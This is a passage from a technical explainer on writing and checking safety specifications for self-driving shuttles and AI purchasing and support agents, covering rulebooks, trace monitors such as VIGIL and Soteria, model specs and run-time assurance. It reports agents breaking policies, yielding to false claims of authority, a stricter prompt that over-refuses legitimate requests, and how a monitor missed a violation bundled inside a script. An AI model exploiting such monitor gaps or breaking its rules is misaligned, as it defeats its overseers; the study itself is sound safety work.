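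When recent failures exceed the threshold, their agent rewrites the description to match what now happens. In their example, an obstacle keeps diverting a patrolling robot from waypoint 1 to waypoint 3, so the robot learns to expect waypoint 3 and plans accordingly. This is sensible for route planning but dangerous for a specification, because if payments started going to the wrong supplier, an agent that updated its own postconditions would come to treat the fault as correct behaviour. The agent can freely revise a working description of its actions, but the postconditions in the specification should change only when a person approves.

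### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a vehicle cannot obey all its rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle, so it must either stay in its lane and hit the obstacle or swerve across a double solid line. If both rules are absolute, the specification does not determine what the car should do.

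The self-driving company nuTonomy used a "rulebook" to handle conflicts between rules. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance, and the rules are ranked by priority. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves across the line to avoid a collision.

Measuring the degree of violation matters when some violation is unavoidable. If a speed rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that has already broken the limit can't improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car brakes even when it can't avoid the collision. Scores like these also avoid the problem with signal temporal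 logic (STL) robustness, which ignores how long a breach lasts.

The order can be incomplete. In another example, a car can get past an obstacle in its lane by squeezing through or by crossing the lane boundary.

| Option | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
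| Cross the boundary to pass | No | Yes | No |

If "do not get blocked" ranks highest and the clearance and lane-keeping rules have no order between them, stopping is the worst option, but the rulebook doesn't rank crossing the lane boundary against squeezing past within the lane. Developers can leave that choice to the planning software or add a priority. The car crosses the boundary if clearance ranks above lane-keeping, and squeezes past if lane-keeping ranks higher.

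Many planners instead add up weighted penalties. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats this as the special case in which all rules have equal importance, and a strict ranking as the case in which every pair of rules has an order. With weights, a large enough saving in journey time can outweigh a small violation of the collision rule. A strict ranking prevents this, but it might also make the shuttle accept a ten-minute delay to avoid a trivial violation of a higher rule. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) allows comfort and efficiency to be rules too, which makes their place in the order especially important.

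Priorities can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. Worn brakes would make keeping a distance a higher priority.

A ranking can also build in a moral judgement that people could dispute. Censi and colleagues change the first example so that swerving would cause a collision with an oncoming car. Their rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that are someone else's fault, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. A car following such a ranking could choose a more harmful collision because the less harmful one would be its fault. They say national regulations based on public debate should ideally set such priorities.

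Unlike a moving shuttle, which is doing something even when it coasts, the purchasing agent can simply not pay. It therefore rarely needs to break a rule, and its approval rule can be absolute. Conflicts still arise with rules that require progress, such as "pay every approved invoice by its due date". If a supplier's bank details change the day before payment is due, the agent should miss the deadline and ask a person, and the specification should state that priority. Tests for contradictory rules can reveal which pairs of rules need a stated priority.

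### VIGIL: order rules for software agents

Agents increasingly load "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular job. Their documentation often contains rules, such as "validate the file before sending it", but many deployments don't enforce them. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates such rules into formulas and checks the agent's trace against them. The system's policy language has six ready-made forms, which cover most of the purchasing agent's needs.

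| Form | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absence | An event never happens | The agent never edits the payroll |
| Precedence | One event happens only after another | The agent pays a large invoice only after approval |
| Response | Another event follows later | A ledger entry follows every payment |
| Bounded response | The other event follows within a set number of events | The ledger entry comes within three events |
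| Resolution | The last version is in order when the run ends | The final draft of an order has passed a budget check |
| Until | After one event, another may not happen until a third does | The agent does not pay an invoice again until someone approves it again |

For other rules, writers can combine "always", "at some earlier point" and "at some later point" directly. The bound in the fourth form counts events, so a deadline in hours needs a different mechanism.

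A statement can require two events to share a value, such as requiring the approval to be for the same invoice as the payment. Li and colleagues describe one shared value per statement. The approval rule has to match both an invoice and a sum, so the simplest solution is to give each approval a number that stands for both.

A language model drafts the formulas from the skill's documentation. A conventional program called a solver then decides whether the agent complied by checking whether the recorded events contradict the formulas. The software can also block a pending tool call that would break a prohibition or whose precondition hasn't been met.

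Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, having labelled 72 as violations and 80 as harmless. Many of the violations depended on the order of several steps. VIGIL detected 69 of them and raised 8 false alarms. A language model that read each whole run and classified it detected 48, with 5 false alarms, while AgentSpec, which checks each action as the agent proposes it, detected 34. On AgentDojo, a benchmark whose violations are mostly visible in a single action, VIGIL and the language model performed almost equally. VIGIL detected 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the language model detected 297 with 34.

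The false-alarm rate would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where violations are presumably much rarer than in the test. If 100 of 10,000 runs broke a rule, VIGIL would detect about 96 of them at the rates in the test. It would also flag about 990 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine.

The errors that Li and colleagues describe came from mistranslated rules and traces that lacked detail. One rule applied to *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left out "bulk" when translating it, so VIGIL flagged a harmless change to a single appointment. VIGIL also missed a violation when the agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original without the required check in between, because the trace recorded only that the script ran. An operator who uses a tool like this should have a person compare each formula with the sentence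 it came from, and avoid giving the agent scripts that combine several regulated steps.

The written rules can be wrong too. In 216 runs of published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which Li and colleagues confirmed 34. Some came from an agent ignoring a clear rule, and others from gaps in the documentation. For example, an NVIDIA workflow set no limit on retries, so the agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors.

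### ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification

Microsoft has released two open-source tools, ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification (ACS). ASSERT turns a written requirement into test conversations and runs them against an agent. ACS adds controls that apply while the agent is working. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* demonstrates both on a banking support agent.

The agent was required to have verified authorisation before reading or changing the data of any customer in a sensitive risk tier. The bank's software already had a correct, tested check for this, but only deposit accounts used it, and the loan, brokerage and client-record services added later never called it. Microsoft compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts. The original violated the requirement in 8% of cases and a version with a more defensive prompt in 6%, a difference of perhaps two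 prompts. A version with an ACS rule that read the customer's risk tier, whichever service held the record, never violated the requirement.

The published rule checks the risk tier after the tool has returned the record. This can work when the tool only reads data, because the software can still withhold the record from the agent. A payment would already have been made by then, so the purchasing agent's approval rule has to run before the call.

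Another failure could not be caught by checking a field, because some customers pressured the agent by claiming authority they had not proved, in requests that otherwise looked normal. Microsoft tried a stricter prompt and a classifier, a model trained to sort requests into categories, on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the violations. But the agent with the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of the cases in which it should have helped, compared with 27% for both the original agent and the one with the classifier.

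Microsoft created these synthetic cases and says they do not show how often such failures happen in real use. But they illustrate why a specification needs to state what the agent must still do. The stricter prompt and the classifier would have scored equally well under a rule that only prohibited yielding to pressure.

### "Reasonable" and "harmful"

Some requirements contain words that don't correspond to any field in a trace. The finance manager might want the purchasing agent to refuse "unreasonable" contract terms, or to avoid emails that "harm" the company's relationship with a supplier. One way to deal with such words is to replace them with numbers, as RSS does when it replaces "reasonable care" with values for response time, acceleration and braking. Someone still has to decide that 8 m/s² is a reasonable limit, but people can debate that figure before a collision instead of arguing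 about a driver's conduct afterwards.

This works less well for contract terms. The manager could require approval for any contract longer than a year or any deposit above 20%. A supplier could then offer an eleven-month contract with a huge cancellation fee, and the agent would accept it. Adding a rule about cancellation fees would help only until a supplier found another term that the rules didn't cover.

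The alternative is to write the requirement in ordinary language and rely on the model to apply it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents of this kind for their models.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the style rules. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

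The Model Spec also addresses conflicts between instructions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company ranked instructions by authority, with "root" rules that nobody can override first, followed by the system, developer and user levels, and then guidelines. This resembles a rulebook, except that the order depends largely on who gave an instruction.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the constitution as a set of principles that guides the models' behaviour and makes the values behind it more transparent. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 gives reasons at length and generally relies on judgement rather than fixed rules, but it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

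### Choosing between formulas and prose

The main argument for prose is that a sentence such as "prefer actions that can be reversed" applies to situations its writer never imagined. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes guidance of this kind, under which agents weigh reversibility, proportion and the risk of bad surprises against finishing the task quickly. The purchasing agent could apply it by choosing a refundable order over a slightly cheaper non-refundable one, although no formula mentions refunds.

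OpenAI also argues against reducing the document to "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about what those words require and greater intelligence doesn't resolve a disagreement about values. Detailed public guidance lets outsiders tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. OpenAI considers a rule good if one reader can write a response that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking it, with some room for judgement in borderline cases. This is close to the definition of a behaviour rule, except that people do the checking.

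Examples help readers agree on how to apply a rule only if they are difficult enough. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises many of the new examples in the October version because several considerations point to the same answer. For instance, an example in which the agent refuses a fraudulent, overpriced and unapproved invoice doesn't help anyone decide what to do about an invoice that is only overpriced.

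The argument for formulas is that software can check them without trusting the model. Publishing the Model Spec doesn't make a model follow it, and OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. Training can also teach a model the right answer for the wrong reasons, so that it behaves differently in a new situation. The Model Spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, so an operator who needs a $5,000 limit has to enforce it elsewhere, for instance in the payment service.

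A writer can choose between a formula and prose for each requirement. If a recorded field is enough to check the requirement, as with sums, invoices and distances, it should be a formula that something outside the agent enforces. If checking the requirement means interpreting meaning, the writer can use prose with examples close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and have two people grade the same traces separately. Where they often disagree, the wording is not yet good enough to trigger an automatic response, and the agent should pass those cases to a person.

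## Testing the specification and the system before deployment

Testing whether a system follows its specification may not reveal mistakes in the specification itself. If the approval rule contains a mistake, the purchasing agent can follow it perfectly and still pay the wrong invoices. Testers therefore need to check that the rules match what their writers intended, as well as that the system follows the rules.

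### Checking the rules

Before anyone runs the system, a solver can check rules written as formulas for contradictions. Suppose the shuttle's makers require it to leave each stop within 30 seconds of opening its doors, and never to move until every passenger is seated. If the solver only looks for a sequence of events that satisfies both rules, it will find one in which everybody sits down quickly. It is more useful to search for a situation in which nothing the shuttle does would satisfy both, such as a passenger taking 40 seconds to sit down. The makers then have to add an exception or specify which rule takes priority.

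A rule can also pass only because its condition never arises. The approval rule applies to payments above $5,000. If the payment log records sums in thousands of dollars, a $6,000 payment appears as 6, so the condition is never true and every trace passes. Logicians call this passing vacuously. To detect it, a tester can replace the rule's requirement with something impossible, such as "if the agent pays more than $5,000, then 1 = 2". If every trace still passes, nothing triggered the rule. A report that the shuttle's rain rule held on 500 journeys should include the number of journeys on which the gauge reached 8 mm/h.

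Other rules are consistent, but no system could be sure of meeting them. "The agent pays every approved invoice by its due date" can't be guaranteed, because a manager may approve an invoice the day after it was due. "The shuttle leaves service five minutes before the rain exceeds 10 mm/h" requires knowing the future. To find such rules, the solver treats the surroundings as an opponent who chooses the weather and the manager's behaviour, and looks for a strategy that satisfies the rule whatever the opponent does. If no such strategy exists, the rule usually needs an assumption. For example, the agent could be required to pay on time only if the approval arrives at least one working day before the due date.

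A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The first draft of the approval rule let one approval in January cover the rest of the year, yet it is consistent and achievable, and large payments trigger it. The writer could catch this mistake by showing the finance manager a few short traces with the rule's verdict on each and asking whether the manager agrees.

### Stress-testing a specification written in prose

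A solver can't check a prose document such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in the Model Spec indirectly, by looking at where models disagree. They reasoned that an ambiguous or incomplete specification leaves models more room to choose differently.

Researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers added variants in which the user already favours one side, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests, and then selected a varied set of 300,000.

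Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the scores for whichever value divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 6 and the other six score 3. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

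Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. A "fail" in this table includes answers whose compliance the judges found ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one model failed | All five failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole set | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
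| Those with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all fail, there may be no acceptable answer. In one case, the requested information could have helped either legitimate research or someone with harmful aims. Providing it broke the safety rules, but refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. The study also found places where the document was too vague to separate good answers from poor ones. When asked for help building self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Only some also suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges considered all of them compliant.

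These percentages do not measure how many defects the Model Spec had, because the five models come from one company and can share a fault. For instance, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec said no topic was off limits. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a tension within the specification, but the models may have been disobeying a clear rule.

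The judges were also unreliable. Any two gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% when a majority of judges had to object, but on 49.4% when one objection was enough. Still, some of the judges' disagreements pointed to unclear wording. One judge failed an explanation of how banks assess loans because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while another accepted it as educational.

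A finance team could use the same method on a small scale by giving several models its written purchasing policy and 50 awkward invoices, then rewriting the parts of the policy that led to different decisions.

### Model checking

Once the rules are sound, the makers can test whether the system obeys them. In model checking, an engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another. A program then explores every state the system can reach from its starting point. If any path breaks a rule, the program prints that path.

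Suppose the purchasing agent's payment software sends a payment again whenever the bank doesn't reply. A model checker might return this path:

1. A manager approves invoice 17.
2. The software sends the payment.
3. The bank pays the supplier, but its reply gets lost.
4. The software sends the payment again, and the bank pays twice.

Testers with a reliable connection might never see this failure. The model checker finds it because the model includes lost replies. If the engineer had left them out, the checker would have reported that the software was correct.

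The number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so a system with 20 variables has about a million states and one with 40 has about a trillion. Modern model checkers can handle many states together, but engineers still usually have to simplify the model.

Nobody can list the states of a large language model in this way. The engineer can instead assume that the model may propose any tool call at any moment, and check whether the surrounding software blocks the forbidden ones. If the $5,000 rule holds under that assumption, it holds whatever the language model does. This method doesn't work for rules that require progress, because the assumption also allows the model to propose no tool calls at all.

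### Searching for failures in simulation

The shuttle's speed, position and surroundings vary continuously, so its makers cannot test every combination. They can use a simulator to search for the worst ones, guided by robustness values, which measure how close each run came to breaking a rule.

One rule is that the shuttle never drives to within 1 m of a pedestrian. In the test, the shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s when somebody steps into the road, and it covers 5 m before it starts to brake. The search program varies the pedestrian's distance and the braking that the road surface allows, and keeps any change that lowers the robustness.

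| Run | Pedestrian steps out at | Braking | Final gap | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 m | 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | +11.5 |
| 2 | 25 m | 4 m/s² | 7.5 m | +6.5 |
| 3 | 25 m | 3 m/s² | 3.3 m | +2.3 |
| 4 | 23 m | 3 m/s² | 1.3 m | +0.3 |
| 5 | 22 m | 3 m/s² | 0.3 m | −0.7 |

The fifth run breaks the rule and reveals a problem with the following-distance rule, which was based on the assumption that the shuttle can always brake at 4 m/s² or harder. If a wet road within the ODD allows only 3 m/s², the makers have to lower the shuttle's speed in rain or lengthen its following distance.

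The makers need to limit the search to situations the shuttle should be able to handle. Otherwise the program will soon place a pedestrian 3 m ahead, where no vehicle at that speed could stop. The search can also miss sudden failures. If the camera loses sight of pedestrians only when the sun is at a particular angle, the robustness may stay high until the sun reaches that angle, so nothing guides the search towards it. The makers still need random scenarios and ones written by hand, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

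### What 3,000 runs without a failure establish

A search that targets hard cases doesn't show how often the system will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, testers need runs that resemble ordinary use.

Suppose the system fails in a proportion p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

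> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

An error rate of 0.1% may be too high, because an agent that makes 200 purchases a week could make a wrong one every five weeks on average. If a careful driver on the shuttle's route would injure somebody once in a million journeys, the makers would need about three million journeys without an injury to show that the shuttle is at least as safe.

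The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs are 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, there are effectively only 30 runs and the bound is about 10%.
- The runs resemble real use. A thief who has studied the purchasing agent will not send it a random sample of invoices.
- Testers notice every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.
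- The system stays the same. If the developers fix a fault after run 2,900, they have a new version and should start counting again.

### Soteria: verifying an agent's plan

An agent usually decides what to do only after a request arrives, so its developers cannot check its sequence of actions in advance. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan in a small programming language, and the plan is verified before any tool runs.

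In one of their examples, a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The agent plans to look up the booking, check that the passenger made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. But the airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger hasn't already taken any of the flights. The verifier works through every branch of the plan, finds one that reaches the cancellation without this check, and returns the error so the agent can repair the plan. The verifier also checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that every step is reachable, and that the agent never reaches a point with no permitted next step.

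The rules come from the airline's written policy. A language model drafts the formulas and people correct them, which took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks that He and colleagues used. Soteria never broke a rule on 207 tasks with four language models, while the other methods complied on at most 93% of the tasks in any one benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

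Soteria also has a monitor that blocks forbidden calls during the run. He et al. added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks, and most of the improvement in compliance came from the monitor.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
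| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone did little because the agent could depart from its plan. The count of zero violations is less impressive because the monitor enforced the same formulas that defined a violation. He and colleagues corrected some of those formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The higher success rate is better evidence that the whole system is useful.

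Verifying plans can also enforce required steps, which blocking calls cannot. For example, one benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can stop a forbidden call but cannot make the agent read the file, whereas the verifier can reject any plan that omits this step. The main drawback is cost, because Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without safeguards.

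### Guaranteed safe AI

Soteria's verifier knows the airline's tools only through their "contracts", which state what each tool needs and what it returns. If a contract is wrong, the verifier can approve a plan that fails in practice. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), such a system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components:

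- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states the property that the system must have
- a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model

The proof about following distance has the same structure. Its world model is a single-lane road where the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and its specification is that the rear vehicle never hits the vehicle ahead.

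The main objection is that the guarantee covers only the world model, so the vehicles can still collide if a real car brakes harder than the model allows. A learned world model can be wrong in less obvious ways. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to make such a model safe. Errors in what the system observes or remembers, or in how it evaluates a plan, can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

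*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by pointing out that the world model need not be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification. The makers need a model of the payment service, but not of the suppliers, to prove that the purchasing agent never pays more than $5,000 without approval. But proving that the agent never pays a thief would require a model of how thieves behave.

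Another reply is to make the world model pessimistic, so that it includes everything that could really happen and more. A proof about the model then also holds in the real world, but the system may become too cautious to use. For example, a vehicle would keep too far back if it assumed that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly.

Researchers can also try to measure the model's error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that software can analyse formally, and cites work on learning models with measurable error. Suppose a verifier proves that a rule fails in at most 0.1% of simulated runs, and the model's probabilities for whole runs are wrong by at most 0.5 percentage points. The real failure rate is then at most 0.6%. But errors can accumulate, so an error of 0.01 percentage points per step could reach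 10 points over 1,000 steps. The measurement may also not apply in conditions the researchers didn't sample.

These replies are convincing for software that uses a few well-documented tools, because its developers can write an accurate world model and stop the system when a tool violates its contract. They are much weaker for vehicles on city streets, where a proof can support only part of the safety argument.

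### The safety case in the new UN rules

A safety case combines proofs, simulations and road tests into one argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides this into narrower claims, and gives evidence for each. Part of the shuttle's might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shuttle leaves service before rain exceeds its limit | Gauge calibration, and journeys on which the gauge reached 8 mm/h | The gauge becomes less accurate with age |
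| It stops for pedestrians | Simulator searches and tests on a wet track | The simulator overestimates grip |
| It never runs into the vehicle ahead | The following-distance proof | A vehicle brakes harder than 8 m/s² |

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that the usual notation shows how an argument is organised but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

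In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, both centred on a safety case. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is in effect a template, and countries that signed the underlying 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, decide for themselves whether to put it into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries such as Japan and the EU's members, where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as binding on countries that apply it.

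Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. However, the notification that the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also needs an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, a means of recording safety data, and a process for reporting incidents after launch. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, notes that no single test method is sufficient, so the manufacturer has to combine simulation, track tests and real-world driving.

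The testing must also cover the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs that require manufacturers to explain how they chose their scenarios, including those at the ODD's boundaries, and what measures and targets they used to judge coverage. The scenarios must include normal driving, situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and faults in the system. The quoted paragraphs count real-world results towards total coverage, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. Still, a million kilometres in dry weather would reveal little about the shuttle's behaviour in rain.

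Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case. Assessors check whether the tests are relevant and consistent, and whether the simulation, track and road results together cover enough to support the claims. They may also run their own tests. They have few numerical thresholds to apply. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft GTR, which required, for instance, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

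This flexibility lets one regulation cover both a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry, but it also gives manufacturers a lot of influence over the standard they have to meet. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road-safety regulator that comparing a system with a careful human driver is insufficient without objective criteria, and warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human-driver standard but would not presume any approach better than another.

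Governments are already discussing gaps in Regulation No. 185. In a September paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom identified requirements that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan has asked for a review of how the rules apply to "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. If the shuttle used an end-to-end system, its makers could rely on the following-distance proof only if separate software enforced that distance. Otherwise, they would have only tests to support the claim.

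## Monitoring the running system against its rules

Even thorough tests miss situations that a system will meet in service. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists open environments, uncertain perception and incomplete models among the causes, and proposes covering the missed situations with checks that run alongside the system. A monitor makes these checks by comparing the system's trace with the rules, event by event.

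### From a rule to a monitor

A program can generate a monitor from a rule in temporal logic. The monitor has a fixed set of states, each with a verdict. It reads one event at a time, moves to the next state and reports that state's verdict. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the verdict as "satisfied" if the rule holds however the trace continues, "broken" if it fails however the trace continues, and "not yet known" if the outcome depends on what happens next.

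Suppose the purchasing agent must not pay an invoice above $5,000 until a manager approves it. The monitor for one invoice needs three states. It starts in a waiting state, where the verdict is "not yet known". An approval moves it to "satisfied", a payment without approval moves it to "broken", and any other event leaves it waiting. The software starts a new copy of the monitor for each invoice above the threshold, so each invoice has its own verdict.

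| Time | Event | Invoice 17 | Invoice 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 08:50 | Both invoices arrive | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 09:00 | A manager approves invoice 17 | Satisfied | Not yet known |
| 09:05 | The agent pays invoice 17 | Satisfied | Not yet known |
| 09:20 | The agent pays invoice 18 | Satisfied | Broken |
| 09:30 | A manager approves invoice 18 | Satisfied | Broken |

As before, the approval at 09:30 comes too late for invoice 18. Bollig proves that a "satisfied" verdict is as permanent as a "broken" one.

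The general rule covers all future invoices. While the agent is still working, it might break the rule on the next invoice, so the monitor can't report "satisfied". A green light on the finance team's screen means only that the agent hasn't broken the rule so far. If the monitor has a model of what the agent can do, it can sometimes report "satisfied", for example when the finance team permanently closes the agent's account and no further payment is possible.

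Complicated rules can produce enormous monitors. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the usual construction turns a rule's formula into an automaton that can be exponentially larger, then turns the automaton into a monitor that can be exponentially larger again. A bound of the form 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds four billion when n is 5. Most practical rules stay far below this worst case, but writers can reduce the risk by monitoring several short rules separately instead of combining them into one long formula.

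### Rules that no finite trace can settle

Some rules can only ever get one of the two final verdicts, and some can get neither.

| Rule | Can become "satisfied" | Can become "broken" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent does not pay invoice 18 until a manager approves it | Yes | Yes |
| The shuttle's speed never exceeds 10 m/s | No | Yes |
| The shuttle eventually reaches the stop that a passenger requested | Yes | No |
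| The shuttle keeps returning to every stop, forever | No | No |
| From some day onwards, the agent never pays late again | No | No |

*Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. After a thousand visits, the drone might keep returning or never return, so a finite trace can't establish whether it satisfies the rule. The same is true of the rule "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice", because the agent may still pay any outstanding invoice, and a manager may later approve another that it never pays.

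As with other rules that require progress, the writer can add a deadline, such as "the shuttle visits every stop at least once every 40 minutes". For systems that behave randomly, Fischer (2025) proposes in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that the monitor instead predict whether the rule will hold and attach a confidence score. Fischer's method guarantees that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that confidence then grows without limit. The predictions could help an engineer decide which shuttle to inspect first, but they are a poor trigger for a rollback because the engineer can't tell from the guarantee whether a prediction is correct yet.

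A monitor can also remain undecided because the trace doesn't show the relevant fact. Bollig distinguishes faults that never affect the visible events from faults that eventually do, possibly after a very long time. If the shuttle's brakes are weak, for instance, its trace may look normal until it first has to brake hard. The operator can limit the delay by making the shuttle do a hard test stop every morning before passengers board.

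### A trusted controller that takes over

For some rules, detecting a breach after it happens is too late. If the shuttle must never leave its mapped route, the monitor needs to act while the shuttle is still on it. Engineers call this run-time assurance. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, an untrusted main controller normally drives the system. When a monitor detects an approaching breach, a switch passes control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified.

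The Boeing 777 uses this arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised. A secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

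The standards organisation ASTM's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out an architecture for run-time assurance in aircraft and presents it as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. This is especially attractive for learned software. Hobbs and colleagues point out that proving the backup works doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the proof after each update to the main controller. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

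### The shuttle's switching distance

The monitor has to watch for the last moment when the backup can still prevent a breach. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer stop in time.

Suppose the shuttle is approaching the end of its mapped route at speed v. The backup takes t seconds to respond and then brakes at b. It must take over at a distance s from the boundary:

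> s = v·t + v² / (2b)

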